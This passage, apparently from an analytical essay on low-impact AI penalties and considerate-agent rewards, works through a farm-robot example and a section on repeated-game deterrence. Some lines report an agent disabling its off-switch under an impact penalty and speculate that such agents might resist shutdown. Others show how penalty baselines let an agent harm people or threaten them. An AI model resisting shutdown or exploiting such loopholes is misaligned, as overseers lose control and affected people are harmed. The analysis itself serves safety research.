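When both agents have the same abilities, as in the salad scenario, the first agent shuts the fridge out of concern for its own future alone. That concern isn't enough in the peanut scenario, where the first agent has no allergy. It wipes the kitchen down in one step, which would meet its own needs, but leaves traces that prevent the next agent from cooking. An agent rewarded for the next agent's return spends two steps disinfecting. In the salt scenario, a tall agent that expects to be the next user may put the salt on the top shelf, where its shorter successor needs an extra step to reach it.

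### A cap on credit for helping

The considerate agent receives its extra reward when it finishes its task in some final state s′. This equals a coefficient α, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call a caring coefficient, multiplied by a score for s′ and by the usual discount factor. Let V(s′) be the return that someone else can expect from s′ onward. If the agent is unsure who will come next or what they want, it considers several possible functions V, each with a probability P(V). The researchers propose three scores:

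- expected return: Σ P(V) × V(s′)
- worst case: the lowest V(s′) among the possibilities
- capped return: Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state

With the expected return, the agent gains by helping others, as when it preheated the oven. The cap removes credit for making anyone better off than they were at the start. For any single V, we can rewrite the capped score as

min(V(s′), V(s₀)) = V(s₀) − max(V(s₀) − V(s′), 0)

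Since V(s₀) is fixed, this is a decrease-only penalty on other people's losses, with a starting-state baseline and α in place of β. In a one-day example from the farm, without discounting, the neighbour starts with a welfare of 4. Pumping would raise it to 7, but the cap holds the score at 4, so the robot gets no extra reward for pumping. If a fire destroys the crop, the score falls to 0. The robot's reward is therefore 4α higher if it puts the fire out, and it is also higher if the robot stops the neighbour giving part of the crop to a cousin. Other reference states could remove this interference, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues left them to future work.

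The 2021 preprint also points out that an agent with the capped reward might still cause harm and then do just enough good to balance it. The robot could destroy 3 units' worth of the crop for its own convenience, then pump 3 units' worth of water, leaving the neighbour back at 4. Its capped reward would be the same as if it had left the neighbour alone.

An experiment with a doll shows how the three scores treat gains and losses that fall on different people. Six agents who each want to play with the doll enter a gridworld from different points, and the first agent decides where to leave it. With the expected return, it leaves the doll close to the majority. With the worst case, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest distance to go. With the capped return, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would put it farther from agent 6 and the other agents'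 gains earn no credit to offset that loss.

### A coefficient for each person

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also let the designer give each person i a separate coefficient αᵢ. The agent's extra reward is the sum of everyone's expected returns, each multiplied by that person's coefficient. A designer could give a lower coefficient to a neighbour who steals, although the coefficients in their experiments don't respond to anyone's conduct.

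In one experiment, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses agent 2's garden. Agent 2 loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. Agent 1 always gives agent 3 a coefficient of 1. If agent 1 gives agent 2 a coefficient of 0, it walks through the garden. If the coefficient is 1, it walks around the garden. If the coefficient is 10, it loses 50 by building a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the longer path too.

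The fence makes sense given these numbers. If agent 3 would otherwise cross the garden once, the fence spares agent 2 a loss of 20, which is worth 200 to the first agent at a coefficient of 10. Ignoring the extra steps, building it is worthwhile once the coefficient is above 2.5. The first agent then blocks someone else to prevent a harm it would not have caused. An inaction baseline with a decrease-only penalty would give it no reason to do this.

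The 2021 preprint gives more detailed results for Craft-World, a gridworld modelled on Minecraft. Two agents each have to collect wood and a hammer, use a key to enter a factory, make a box and leave, but there is only one key. Each agent loses 1 point per step, and the second agent loses a further 100 if it can't finish. In the version where both agents act at the same time, the results depended on the first agent's coefficient α for the second agent.

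| Coefficient α | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the second agent go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second's by 8, which leaves the total reward unchanged. It is worthwhile only if the first agent values the other's reward more highly than its own.

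More concern for others can reduce the total in a version where the second agent enters after the first has left. At high coefficients, the first agent carries extra wood to the factory at a cost of 12, although the second agent could have fetched its own for the same cost or less.

A tiny coefficient was therefore enough to prevent the worst outcome. But the second agent follows fixed rules, so it always returns the key and never learns from the first agent's behaviour. It can't discover that a generous partner will wait, or take advantage of this by holding the key longer or keeping it. The results measure how much the first agent loses by being considerate when the second agent doesn't exploit that.

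### Estimating what others stand to lose

All of these rewards can only be used if the agent already has some idea of other people's value functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work, along with the difficulty of comparing rewards that different people measure on different scales. For the irrigation robot, misestimating the neighbour's welfare would have the same effect as an error in β.

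In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) proposed that the agent imagine changing places with the other party. The agent estimates the reward it would expect in that position and combines this with its own expected reward, using a weight for selfishness. They tested the method with a robot and a cat that could injure each other in a shared room. Less selfish robots injured the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time during training. The selfish robots did better partly because an injured cat left the room and was no longer a danger. The swap works best for experiences that most bodies share, such as physical harm. It is less reliable where the two parties want different things, as the neighbour and the robot do with the water in the tank.

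*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* combines this change of perspective with randomly generated goals. The experiments are based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang breaks a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and loses 0.01 for each step. Some vats contain a trapped person, whom the agent can free only by smashing the vat. The task reward is the same whether or not it does.

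The agent learns a value Qᵢ(s, a) for each of N random goals, which estimates how well it could pursue goal i after taking action a in state s. From these values it computes two terms:

side-effect penalty = (1/N) × Σ |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op))|

empathy term = (1/N) × Σ (Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, no-op))

The penalty counts only decreases in the agent's own abilities. The empathy term counts both gains and losses, calculated from the other person's position, s_other, so helping the person raises the reward and harming them lowers it. The total reward is the task reward minus the weighted penalty plus the weighted empathy term, all divided by the average of the two weights. During training, the agent can fall into a vat and stay stuck there until the episode ends. It therefore learns that a trapped agent can achieve very little, and it applies the same values to a trapped person.

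The researchers then removed each term in turn. The figures below are averages over the last 100 training episodes.

| Situation and result | Task reward only | Task and penalty | Task and empathy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat on the shortest route: vats left whole | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Person in a vat on the shortest route: people rescued | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
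| Person in a vat off the shortest route: people rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With only the task reward, the agent rescued people when their vat stood in its way and ignored them otherwise. Adding the side-effect penalty cut rescues on the shortest route from 98.7% to 0.3%. A decrease-only penalty doesn't penalise freeing someone, but it does penalise breaking the vat, because that reduces the agent's own options. It also doesn't count what the trapped person gains. The penalty would discourage the irrigation robot in the same way if it had to break down a fence to reach the fire. The empathy term restored the rescues, and with both terms the agent also left empty vats alone. In a layout where smashing from the nearest square would have broken a second, empty vat, the agent walked further to break only the occupied one.

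The environments are small and don't include an off-switch. The penalty on the agent's own abilities counts only decreases. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled its off-switch under a penalty of this form, so an agent of this kind might resist shutdown. The trapped people never move and have done nothing to the agent. The empathy term depends on the other person's position, not their conduct, so the agent would gain just as much by freeing a thief who had fallen in while stealing the water.

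## Pricing each response: helping, withdrawing, blocking and imposing a cost

The irrigation robot's neighbour is now taking water from its tank. As before, the neighbour has a daily welfare of 4 on their own, help adds 3, stolen water adds 2, and damage to the crop subtracts 3. We also assume that the stolen water is worth 2 to the owner's field. The decrease-only penalty applies to the neighbour's welfare over a single day, in which the robot takes at most one action.

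The robot can supply water to its neighbour in two ways. Renewed help uses a pump that the robot has to start every morning, so the help stops if the robot does nothing. Standing help uses a gate that the robot opens once, after which water runs along a ditch to the neighbour's field until somebody closes the gate. Either way, the neighbour gains 3 a day from the water and the robot's side loses 1.

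### The charges

The penalties below are original calculations that apply the penalty formula from Krakovna and colleagues to the farm. Each cell gives the neighbour's welfare for the day, followed by the robot's penalty.

| Response | Pump, stepwise inaction baseline | Gate, stepwise inaction baseline | Gate, initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's welfare in the baseline state | 6 | 9 | 6 |
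| Keep helping | 9, no charge | 9, no charge | 9, no charge |
| Withdraw help | 6, no charge | 6, 3β | 6, no charge |
| Lock the tank | 4, 2β | 7, 2β | 7, no charge |
| Damage the crop | 3, 3β | 6, 3β | 6, no charge |

In the first column, a robot that does nothing leaves the pump off and the tank open, so the neighbour has 4 + 2 = 6. Pumping raises this to 9, but a decrease-only penalty ignores the gain. Withdrawing help is the same as doing nothing, so the neighbour still has 6. If the robot spends the day's action on the lock, the neighbour gets neither pumped nor stolen water and has 4, a loss of 2. If it damages the crop instead, the neighbour has 3, a loss of 3.

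In the second column, doing nothing leaves both the gate and the tank open, and the neighbour has 9. The third column compares the same farm with a world in which the robot never acted and so never opened the gate. The neighbour would have 6 in that world, assuming they would have raided the tank anyway, and none of the four responses leaves them with less than that.

### Helping a thief and ceasing to help

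When the robot runs a pump, neither helping nor withdrawing incurs an impact penalty, so it pumps only if its bonus for doing so exceeds the 1 it loses by pumping. Without the bonus, it would have stopped pumping for an honest neighbour too, so its withdrawal isn't a response to the theft, though it may still affect the thief. If the bonus is large enough, the robot also pumps for the thief, unless the bonus depends on the neighbour's conduct.

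A penalty only shows an agent what to avoid, so Li and Shi's general advice is to pair it with a credit for the behaviour the designer wants. When they removed the credit, their agents learned compliance more slowly and less steadily.

Helping avoids a penalty only if nobody else loses by it. If the pumped water would otherwise have reached a third farmer, who loses 1 a day without it, and the penalty counts each person's losses separately, pumping incurs a penalty of β. The neighbour's gain of 3 doesn't offset that penalty, and the bonus for pumping has to exceed 1 + β.

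*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a similar effect in language-model agents asked for favours, some of which can harm an absent team. When the researchers penalised favours that harmed this team, the rate of harm among favours designed to carry the risk fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of those who asked fell by the same amount. The researchers also tried an automatic check that told agents about downstream errors their earlier changes had caused. The results suggest that agents with this feedback could keep granting favours and choose safer ways to do so.

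### When the robot stops guarding its tank

Locking the tank saves water worth 2 and costs 0.5, so the robot's side gains 1.5. The penalty is 2β. The robot therefore locks the tank only if

1.5 > 2β, or β < 0.75

Above that value, the robot leaves the tank open and allows the theft, because the baseline state includes the stolen water. The neighbour has 6 if the robot does nothing, and 2 of that comes from the tank, so locking the tank counts as a loss to the neighbour even though it only keeps the owner's water where it belongs. The formula would give the same result if the neighbour had a right to that water.

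We can generalise this to a theft of any size. Let x be the amount stolen, worth the same to both sides, and let k be the cost of the lock. The robot locks the tank if x − k > βx, which means

β < 1 − k/x

The threshold rises with the size of the theft but never reaches 1. It is 0.95 for a theft of 10 and a lock that costs 0.5. At β = 1 or above, the robot won't lock the tank however much the neighbour takes, even if the lock costs nothing. It would do so only if the water were worth more to the owner than to the thief.

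The starting-state baseline gives different penalties. If the robot arrived before the theft began and before giving any help, the neighbour's baseline welfare is 4. Locking the tank returns them to 4, so the penalty is zero. Damaging the crop with the pump off leaves them at 3, and the penalty is only β because the stolen water makes up for two of the three units they lose. This baseline therefore lets the robot protect its tank without penalty, but the neighbour's theft also lowers the penalty for harming them.

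A designer who worries about mistakes in the task reward has a reason to set β high. Lindner and colleagues quote Turner and colleagues, who loosely interpret this weight as a measure of how wrong the designer thinks the specified reward might be. On the farm, a high β also makes the robot easier to rob.

The threshold of 0.75 depends on the limit of one action a day. If the robot could lock the tank and run the pump on the same day, the neighbour would have 7, which is above the baseline of 6, so there would be no penalty. Together the two actions lose 1.5 and save 2, for a net gain of 0.5. This is better than locking the tank alone when β is above 0.5. The robot would then lock its tank at any β, but above 0.5 it would also pump water for the thief to avoid the penalty.

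A designer can close this route by scoring each source of benefit separately. The general form that Krakovna and colleagues give for deviation measures is

d = Σ wₓ × f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(actual))

where x runs over sources of value, wₓ is the weight of each source and f is the decrease-only or the absolute rule. If pumped water and tank water are separate sources with a weight of 1, f applies to each before the sum. The lost tank water then counts as 2 whether or not the pump is running, and the threshold is 0.75 again.

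### A pump and an open gate

Withdrawing help lowers the neighbour's welfare from 9 to 6 in both versions of the farm, but the robot's penalty is zero with a pump and 3β with a gate. Damaging the crop also carries a penalty of 3β. With a gate, then, the penalty is the same for ending a gift as for destroying something the neighbour already owned, although many people would see a moral difference.

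Closing the gate saves the robot's side 1 unit, so over one day the robot will close it only if β is below 1/3. Between 1/3 and 0.75, it locks the tank but leaves the gate open. Above 0.75, it leaves the tank unlocked and the gate open, so the thief keeps both the help and the stolen water.

The penalty can depend on a minor detail of the equipment. A pump that needs someone to press a button each morning counts as renewed help. If the owner replaces the button with a timer that runs the pump until someone cancels it, the pump counts as standing help, and stopping it incurs a penalty of 3β.

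The open front door in the shopping example becomes part of the stepwise baseline in the same way. Closing the gate adds a penalty of its own, because it takes something from the neighbour.

In some formal definitions of harm, the default depends on what people owe one another. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) gives an example in which Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she has no obligation to give them, the default is that she keeps them, and she hasn't harmed him. If she does have an obligation, the default is that he receives them, and keeping them harms him. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) makes a similar point with an example in which Batman doesn't tip his waiter. The waiter is harmed if the default is that he gets a tip, but in European countries where nobody expects one, a default of no tip is reasonable. According to the paper, reasonable people can disagree about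 the right default.

In the farm example, either definition would treat the pump and the gate alike. Leaving the pump off and closing the gate are both harms if years of watering have created an obligation, and neither is a harm if the robot owes a thief no water. The no-op treats them differently because it depends only on what the equipment does when nobody touches it. But a programmer can usually find out what the equipment will do, while the owner and the neighbour may never agree on what the robot owes.

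### Losses that outlast the day

A closed gate stays closed, so the neighbour keeps losing 3 every day. An inaction rollout includes these later losses, which a one-day comparison misses. In the version by Krakovna and colleagues, the penalty adds up the discounted losses on all future days and multiplies the total by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 3 on one day counts as 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. A loss of 3 every day has a discounted total of 30 and counts as 0.1 × 30 = 3.

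If the damage to the crop lasts only a day, the robot's penalty for it is 0.3β. The penalty for closing the gate is still 3β, so the robot is penalized ten times as much for ending its gift as for damaging the crop.

The robot may have meant to close the gate for just one day, as a warning. The rollout can't reflect this, because in it the robot does nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps, where the forecast includes the jump but not the movements the agent would make to land. Similarly, the forecast for the farm includes closing the gate but not reopening it the next morning. When the robot does reopen the gate, this doesn't offset the earlier penalty if only decreases are penalized.

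*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, discusses an alternative in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing for the same period. In a one-week plan, closing the gate on Monday and reopening it on Tuesday would count as a single loss of 3. Leaving it closed all week would count as 21, without discounting. The penalty for a short warning would then equal the penalty for a day's damage to the crop.

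### Choosing β to allow the lock but protect the crop

A designer would probably want a value of β that lets the robot lock its tank but stops it from damaging the crop. Damaging the crop brings the robot no direct benefit, so over a single day any value below 0.75 works. This changes if the damage frightens the neighbour.

Suppose one day's damage to the crop would keep the neighbour away from the tank for the next two days. This would save water worth 4 at a loss of 1, for a net gain of 3. Locking the tank on those two days would produce the same total saving and loss. But the penalty is 2β for each lock, or 4β in total, compared with 3β for the damage. Without a rollout, the robot therefore prefers damaging the crop to locking the tank at every positive value of the weight β.

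This is a problem for the usual way of finding β, in which designers start with a high value and lower it until the agent behaves well. Lindner and colleagues, who describe this method, warn that a fixed step size may take the agent straight from doing nothing to unsafe behaviour. On this farm even tiny steps wouldn't help, because the robot does nothing about the theft when β is above 1 and starts damaging the crop as soon as β falls below 1.

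A rollout can put the two responses back in the right order. Fear keeps the neighbour from stealing water for two days, a loss of 4 that the forecast adds to the damage. If the forecast counts every day in full, the penalty is 7β for damaging the crop and still 4β for the two locks. But this works only if the forecast predicts that the neighbour will be frightened. A model that predicts weather and machinery well but people badly would leave out the 4, and the robot would again prefer to damage the crop.

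The experiments with trapped people in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* were less sensitive to the weights. Values between 1 and 20 gave nearly identical results in most environments, though a weight of 1 on both the penalty and the empathy term was too low to stop the agent from smashing empty vats. The agent could gain at most a few steps by causing damage, and it never had to choose between a mild and a harsh way of stopping a thief.

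### Past help as a licence to harm

The initial inaction baseline removes the penalty for closing the gate, but also the penalty for damaging the crop. The neighbour has 9 with the gate and the tank open. Damaging the crop brings them down to 6, which is what they would have had if the robot had never acted, so the deviation is 0.

A neighbour whom the robot has never helped has better protection. They have 6 in both the baseline and actual states, so damaging their crop leaves them at 3 and incurs a penalty of 3β. If a reciprocity term rewards the robot for retaliating, that reward has to exceed 1 + 3β before the robot will harm this neighbour, but only 1 before it will harm one it has helped. At β = 1, these thresholds are 4 and 1.

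The result doesn't depend on the theft. An honest neighbour with an open gate has 7 and would have had 4 without the robot, so damaging their crop until they have 4 also carries no penalty. Once the robot has helped someone, it can harm them without penalty, up to the amount it helped them, whatever they have done.

The credit can also grow. It is only 3 in the table because the measure covers one day's welfare. If the measure were the neighbour's savings, and they saved everything the water earned them, 30 days of help would put them 90 ahead of the baseline. The robot could then damage the crop on 30 days before incurring any penalty. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues noticed that an agent might make up for harm with just enough good. Here the good comes first, and the robot may have done it without planning any later harm.

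With an absolute penalty, the initial inaction baseline gives the robot a reason to make the neighbour worse off. The open gate keeps the neighbour 3 above the baseline, so the robot incurs a penalty of 3β every day. Closing the gate is the easiest way to end the penalty. If the gate has rusted open, the robot can lock the tank instead, which leaves the neighbour at 7 and reduces the daily penalty to β. Damaging the crop reduces it to 0, and when β is above 2.5, removing that last β outweighs the water the robot would have kept by locking the tank.

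Planning over a fixed period, as *Low impact agency* describes, would give the robot credit only for help that began within that period. If the robot opens the gate on Monday under a plan for the week and damages the crop on Friday, the baseline is a week with the gate closed, and the damage incurs no penalty. If it opened the gate the week before, the gate is open in the baseline too, and the damage incurs a penalty of 3β. The review calls this a possible middle ground because some offsetting is desirable, and a longer period allows more of it. On the farm, a longer period also lets the robot count older help as credit.

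### A fire and a lock

Now suppose a fire threatens the thief's crop, which is worth 4. As before, the robot incurs no penalty for standing by under either inaction baseline. If the robot locks the tank on an ordinary day with the pump off, the neighbour loses 2, all of it water that belonged to the robot's owner, and the penalty is 2β. The robot is therefore penalised more for the loss of 2 than for the loss of 4, whatever the value of β.

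This matters most if another part of the reward gives the robot a reason to hurt the thief. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could set the coefficients in their method to make an agent deliberately reduce other people's welfare. Suppose a reciprocity term gives the robot a reward of c for each unit the thief loses. The table shows the value of c above which each response is worthwhile, with the pump and the stepwise inaction baseline.

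| Response | Thief's loss | Robot's total gain | Worthwhile at β = 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the crop burn | 4 | 4c | c is above 0 |
| Lock the tank | 2 | 2c + 1.5 − 2β | c is above 0.25 |
| Damage the crop | 3 | 3c − 1 − 3β | c is above about 1.33 |

The penalty restrains a spiteful robot from damaging the crop but does nothing about the fire, which causes the largest of the three losses. Raising β would widen the gap between the two and also make the robot less willing to lock its tank.

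### The winding road

In Krakovna and colleagues' example of a car on a winding road, spilled coffee incurs no penalty because doing nothing would crash the car. Switching to the initial inaction baseline doesn't necessarily help. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving, so doing nothing from the start would also mean a crash.

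A similar case arises on the farm if the robot has to adjust a sluice all day to keep a river out of the neighbour's field. If the robot did nothing, the flood would destroy the crop and the neighbour's baseline welfare would be only 2, all of it from stolen water. A robot that works the sluice but also damages the crop leaves the neighbour with 4 + 2 − 3 = 3, which is above the baseline, so it incurs no penalty for the damage. Locking the tank incurs no penalty either. The more the neighbour depends on the robot's constant attention, the more harm the robot can do them without a penalty.

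A baseline in which the robot keeps working the sluice would correct this. The neighbour would have 6, and the penalty for damaging the crop would be 3β again. But the designer would have to know about the sluice.

*Counterfactual harm* uses a narrower comparison for pre-emption, where another cause would have produced the same loss. If Alice robs Bob, the comparison removes her robbery but keeps other events as they actually were, so Bob counts as harmed even if he would have lost his property anyway. On the farm, this would mean removing the crop damage while keeping the robot at the sluice, which again gives a loss of 3. The agent would need a causal model that separates its own actions in this way, and a single forecast of what follows from the no-op doesn't provide one.

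Vika's example of a car moving towards a pedestrian adds a timing problem. With a rollout, the agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it speeds up, even if it later stops. After that, it receives no further penalty for driving on, but probably does for stopping.

The same would happen if the robot had dug the channel that now threatens the neighbour's field. It would have incurred a penalty for the predicted flood on the day it dug the channel, and the flood would have been part of the stepwise baseline from then on. If the neighbour later started stealing, the robot could leave the sluice and let the field flood without further penalty.

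## Checking whether withdrawing help deters defection

When β is above 1 and the neighbour steals, the irrigation robot can only stop pumping. It does not lock its tank or damage the neighbour's crop. Whether stopping deters the neighbour from stealing depends on what they expect to lose on later days, so we have to treat the situation as a repeated game. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choices many times, and each can respond to what the other did before.

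Suppose the robot pumps for the neighbour every morning until they first take water from the tank, and then never pumps for them again. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. As before, the help is worth h = 3 a day to the neighbour, the water they can take is worth g = 2, and the damage the robot could do to their crop is k = 3. The neighbour knows the robot's rule and has a daily discount factor of δ.

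### How patient the neighbour has to be

A neighbour who starts stealing gains g every day from today, because the tank stays open, and loses h every day from tomorrow. One unit a day is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total if it starts today and δ/(1 − δ) if it starts tomorrow. Honesty therefore pays if

δh/(1 − δ) ≥ g/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ g/h

With these numbers, the threshold for δ is 2/3 (about 0.67). At δ = 0.9, an honest neighbour can expect a total of 7/0.1 = 70. A thief gets 9 on the first day and 6 on every later day, for an expected total of 63. At δ = 0.5, the totals are 14 for honesty and 15 for theft, so the neighbour steals.

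If the robot also locks the tank from the second day, the thief gains g only once. Honesty is then at least as good as theft if g ≤ δh/(1 − δ), so the threshold for δ is g/(h + g). If the robot damages the crop every day as well, the thief loses h + k a day instead of h, and the threshold is g/(h + g + k). This last response needs two actions a day, which the one-day calculations didn't allow.

| Robot's response from the day after the theft | Neighbour's daily welfare | Lowest δ at which honesty pays | With g = 2 | With g = 4 |
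|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw help | 4 + g | g/h | 0.67 | Never |
| Withdraw help and lock the tank | 4 | g/(h + g) | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Withdraw help and damage the crop | 4 + g − k | g/(h + k) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| All three | 4 − k | g/(h + g + k) | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Withdrawing help never deters defection on its own if the help is worth less to the defector than what they can take. If a neighbour can take 4 a day from the tank and the pump is worth less than that to them, they will prefer the tank, however patient they are.

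A daily discount factor of 0.67 is very low. Someone with that factor would give water due in a week only 6% of the weight of water today, and most people are more patient than that. But δ also has to include the chance that the dealings end. If there is a one in four chance each day that the neighbour moves away, δ can't exceed 0.75. If the neighbour also discounts by a factor of 0.85 per day, δ falls to 0.64, which is too low for withdrawing help to deter defection.

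Slow detection raises the threshold too. If the robot stops pumping n days after the first theft, the neighbour gains g from the start but loses h only from day n, so the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ g/h. With a week's delay, δ must be at least 0.94.

A known end date need not lead the neighbour to steal from the start. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, recall the standard result for two self-interested players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If both know which round is the last, they defect in every round. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. This reasoning doesn't apply to a robot that sticks to its rule, because the robot keeps pumping until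 it sees a theft. A neighbour whose δ is above 0.67 therefore waits until the last day to steal.

Permanent withdrawal is also harsher than necessary to deter a patient neighbour. Suppose the robot stops pumping for a fixed number of days, and further thefts during those days don't extend the period. The thief loses 3 − 2 = 1 per day compared with an honest neighbour. At δ = 0.9, the discounted loss over two days is 1.71, which is less than the 2 gained by the first theft, but over three days it is 2.44, so three days are enough. A short withdrawal also does less harm if the robot has mistaken a leak for a theft.

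### The folk theorem and the lowest payoff

The thresholds are an instance of the folk theorem, a family of results about which outcomes patient players can sustain in a repeated game. A player's reservation value, also called the minimax payoff, is the lowest payoff that the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the two-player version that Fudenberg and Maskin proved, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives both of them more than their reservation values.

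On the farm, the neighbour's reservation value is 1, because the robot can leave the pump off, lock the tank and damage the crop, and the neighbour can do nothing to raise their welfare above 4 − 3 = 1. A robot limited to inaction can only leave them with 6, because they can still take water from the tank.

Every threshold in the table follows from the level v to which the robot can reduce the neighbour. An honest neighbour has 7 and a thief has 9 on the first day, so honesty pays if

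δ ≥ (9 − 7)/(9 − v)

For v = 6 this gives 0.67, and for v = 1 it gives 0.25. A robot that can only withdraw help therefore needs a more patient neighbour than one that can use force.

The same restriction protects the neighbour. If they could hand over part of their own crop each day, a robot free to use any of its responses could in principle use threats to keep them just above 1. A robot that can only stop pumping can't make them accept less than 6, because they could ignore its threats and still have 6.

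Withdrawal resembles the threat in James Friedman's older, simpler version of the theorem. After any defection, his players return permanently to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, in which neither could do better by changing only their own action. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that this threat is milder than holding the defector to the minimum, so it supports fewer outcomes. Manea notes in his MIT lectures, *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* (2016), that the two threats coincide in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection already leaves each player with their minimum. They differ on the farm because the robot could hurt the neighbour in a way that it wouldn't in a single day's dealings.

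The robot's choice in a single day depends on the penalty weight, β. Below the one-day threshold of 0.75, it leaves the pump off and locks the tank, so the thief has 4. Above 0.75, it leaves the tank open, so the thief has 6. Raising β past 0.75 therefore raises the patience the neighbour needs from 0.40 to 0.67.

### Whether the robot would carry out its threat

A threat deters only if the neighbour believes it. Fudenberg and Maskin stress that holding a defector to the minimum may not be in the punishers' interest after the defection. One remedy is to threaten punishers with punishment if they fail to act, and to back up that threat in the same way.

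Withdrawing help needs less support than damaging the crop. Against a neighbour who steals every day, the robot's side loses 3 a day if it keeps pumping (1 for the pumping and 2 for the stolen water) and 2 a day if it stops. If it also damages the crop, it loses 3 a day and incurs a penalty of 3β. The neighbour can see that withdrawal saves the robot's side 1 a day and that damaging the crop cancels this saving.

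This assumes that the robot's reward matches its side's losses. But the robot pumps only because it earns a bonus for pumping. Unless that bonus depends on the neighbour's conduct, stopping would lower the robot's reward, so its threat to stop would not be credible. With standing help, the robot is also penalised for closing the gate, even when the neighbour is a thief.

The neighbour may also expect to be forgiven. With the pump off and the tank open, the neighbour has 6 and the robot's side loses 2 a day. If they returned to their old arrangement, the neighbour would have 7 and the robot's side would lose only 1. Both would gain, so an owner might well override a permanent withdrawal. A neighbour who foresees this has less to fear from the threat of one, and would find a three-day withdrawal easier to believe.

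Locking the tank removes the owner's motive to forgive, because locking loses only 0.5 a day while pumping loses 1. But an owner who cares only about the water would do better to lock the tank on the first day and never pump. Withdrawing help is most useful as a deterrent where the tank can't be locked, where a high β keeps the robot from locking it, or where the owner wants the neighbour to have the water.

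Punishing someone at an immediate loss can still bring a later gain if other people learn of it. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* presents a model in which retaliation may persist because it builds a reputation that deters others, provided they can give up some of their own payoff to find out about recent punishments. That could apply to a robot with many neighbours, but if it has only one, the gain has to come from that neighbour's later conduct.

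### Punishment in groups

These calculations assume that both sides know the payoffs and reason correctly. Experiments test how people behave when those assumptions may not hold. Most compare public goods games with and without costly punishment. In a public goods game, each member of a group chooses how much money to put into a common fund that benefits everyone.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) tested 112 students in Zurich in groups of four. In every period, each student received 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens and the group received 1.6 in total. The students played ten periods this way and another ten in which they could also pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing the contributions. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings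 for the period by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

Some groups stayed together and others were reshuffled every period. The table shows the average number of tokens contributed out of 20.

| Groups | All periods, no punishment | All periods, punishment | Last period, no punishment | Last period, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
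| Members reshuffled | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Punishment lowered total earnings at first, because it was expensive and people used it often. By the last period, earnings were about 20% higher with punishment in stable groups and about 10% higher in reshuffled ones.

When members could not punish free riders, they could respond only by contributing less, which is a form of withdrawal, and cooperation collapsed. But contributing less reduced everyone's earnings, including those of members who had contributed fully. The robot can stop pumping for one neighbour and keep helping the rest, so the collapse is weak evidence against withdrawing help from one person.

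It is also uncertain whether punishment changed people's behaviour. In the stable groups, students who were punished after contributing less than the full amount gave more in the next period in 89% of cases. In *Punishment*, a review of the field, Raihani and Bshary (2019) object that such analyses don't separate the effect of punishment from that of other members' contributions. Someone who sees others giving more may give more for that reason alone.

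In the largest recent test, the value of punishment varied widely with the setting. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions. Groups had 2 to 20 people, and games lasted up to 30 rounds. Each condition with punishment had a matching one without it.

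In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what people had. But it lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes fully. A second wave repeated a smaller set of new conditions 8 to 12 times each. Punishment lowered efficiency there from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect varied widely between conditions. Punishment cut efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in one second-wave condition and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

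The best predictor of whether punishment helped was whether players could talk. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could talk. The ratio of a punishment's cost to the harm it did made almost no difference to the predictions, though Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have missed an effect. They also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict the second-wave results, and none did better than the model.

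A designer therefore can't assume that giving the robot a way to punish would leave the neighbour and the owner better off overall. The result on communication also suggests that the robot should announce its rule in advance. However, that evidence comes from groups whose members could punish, not from pairs in which one side could only withdraw help.

### Punishment and withdrawal in pairs

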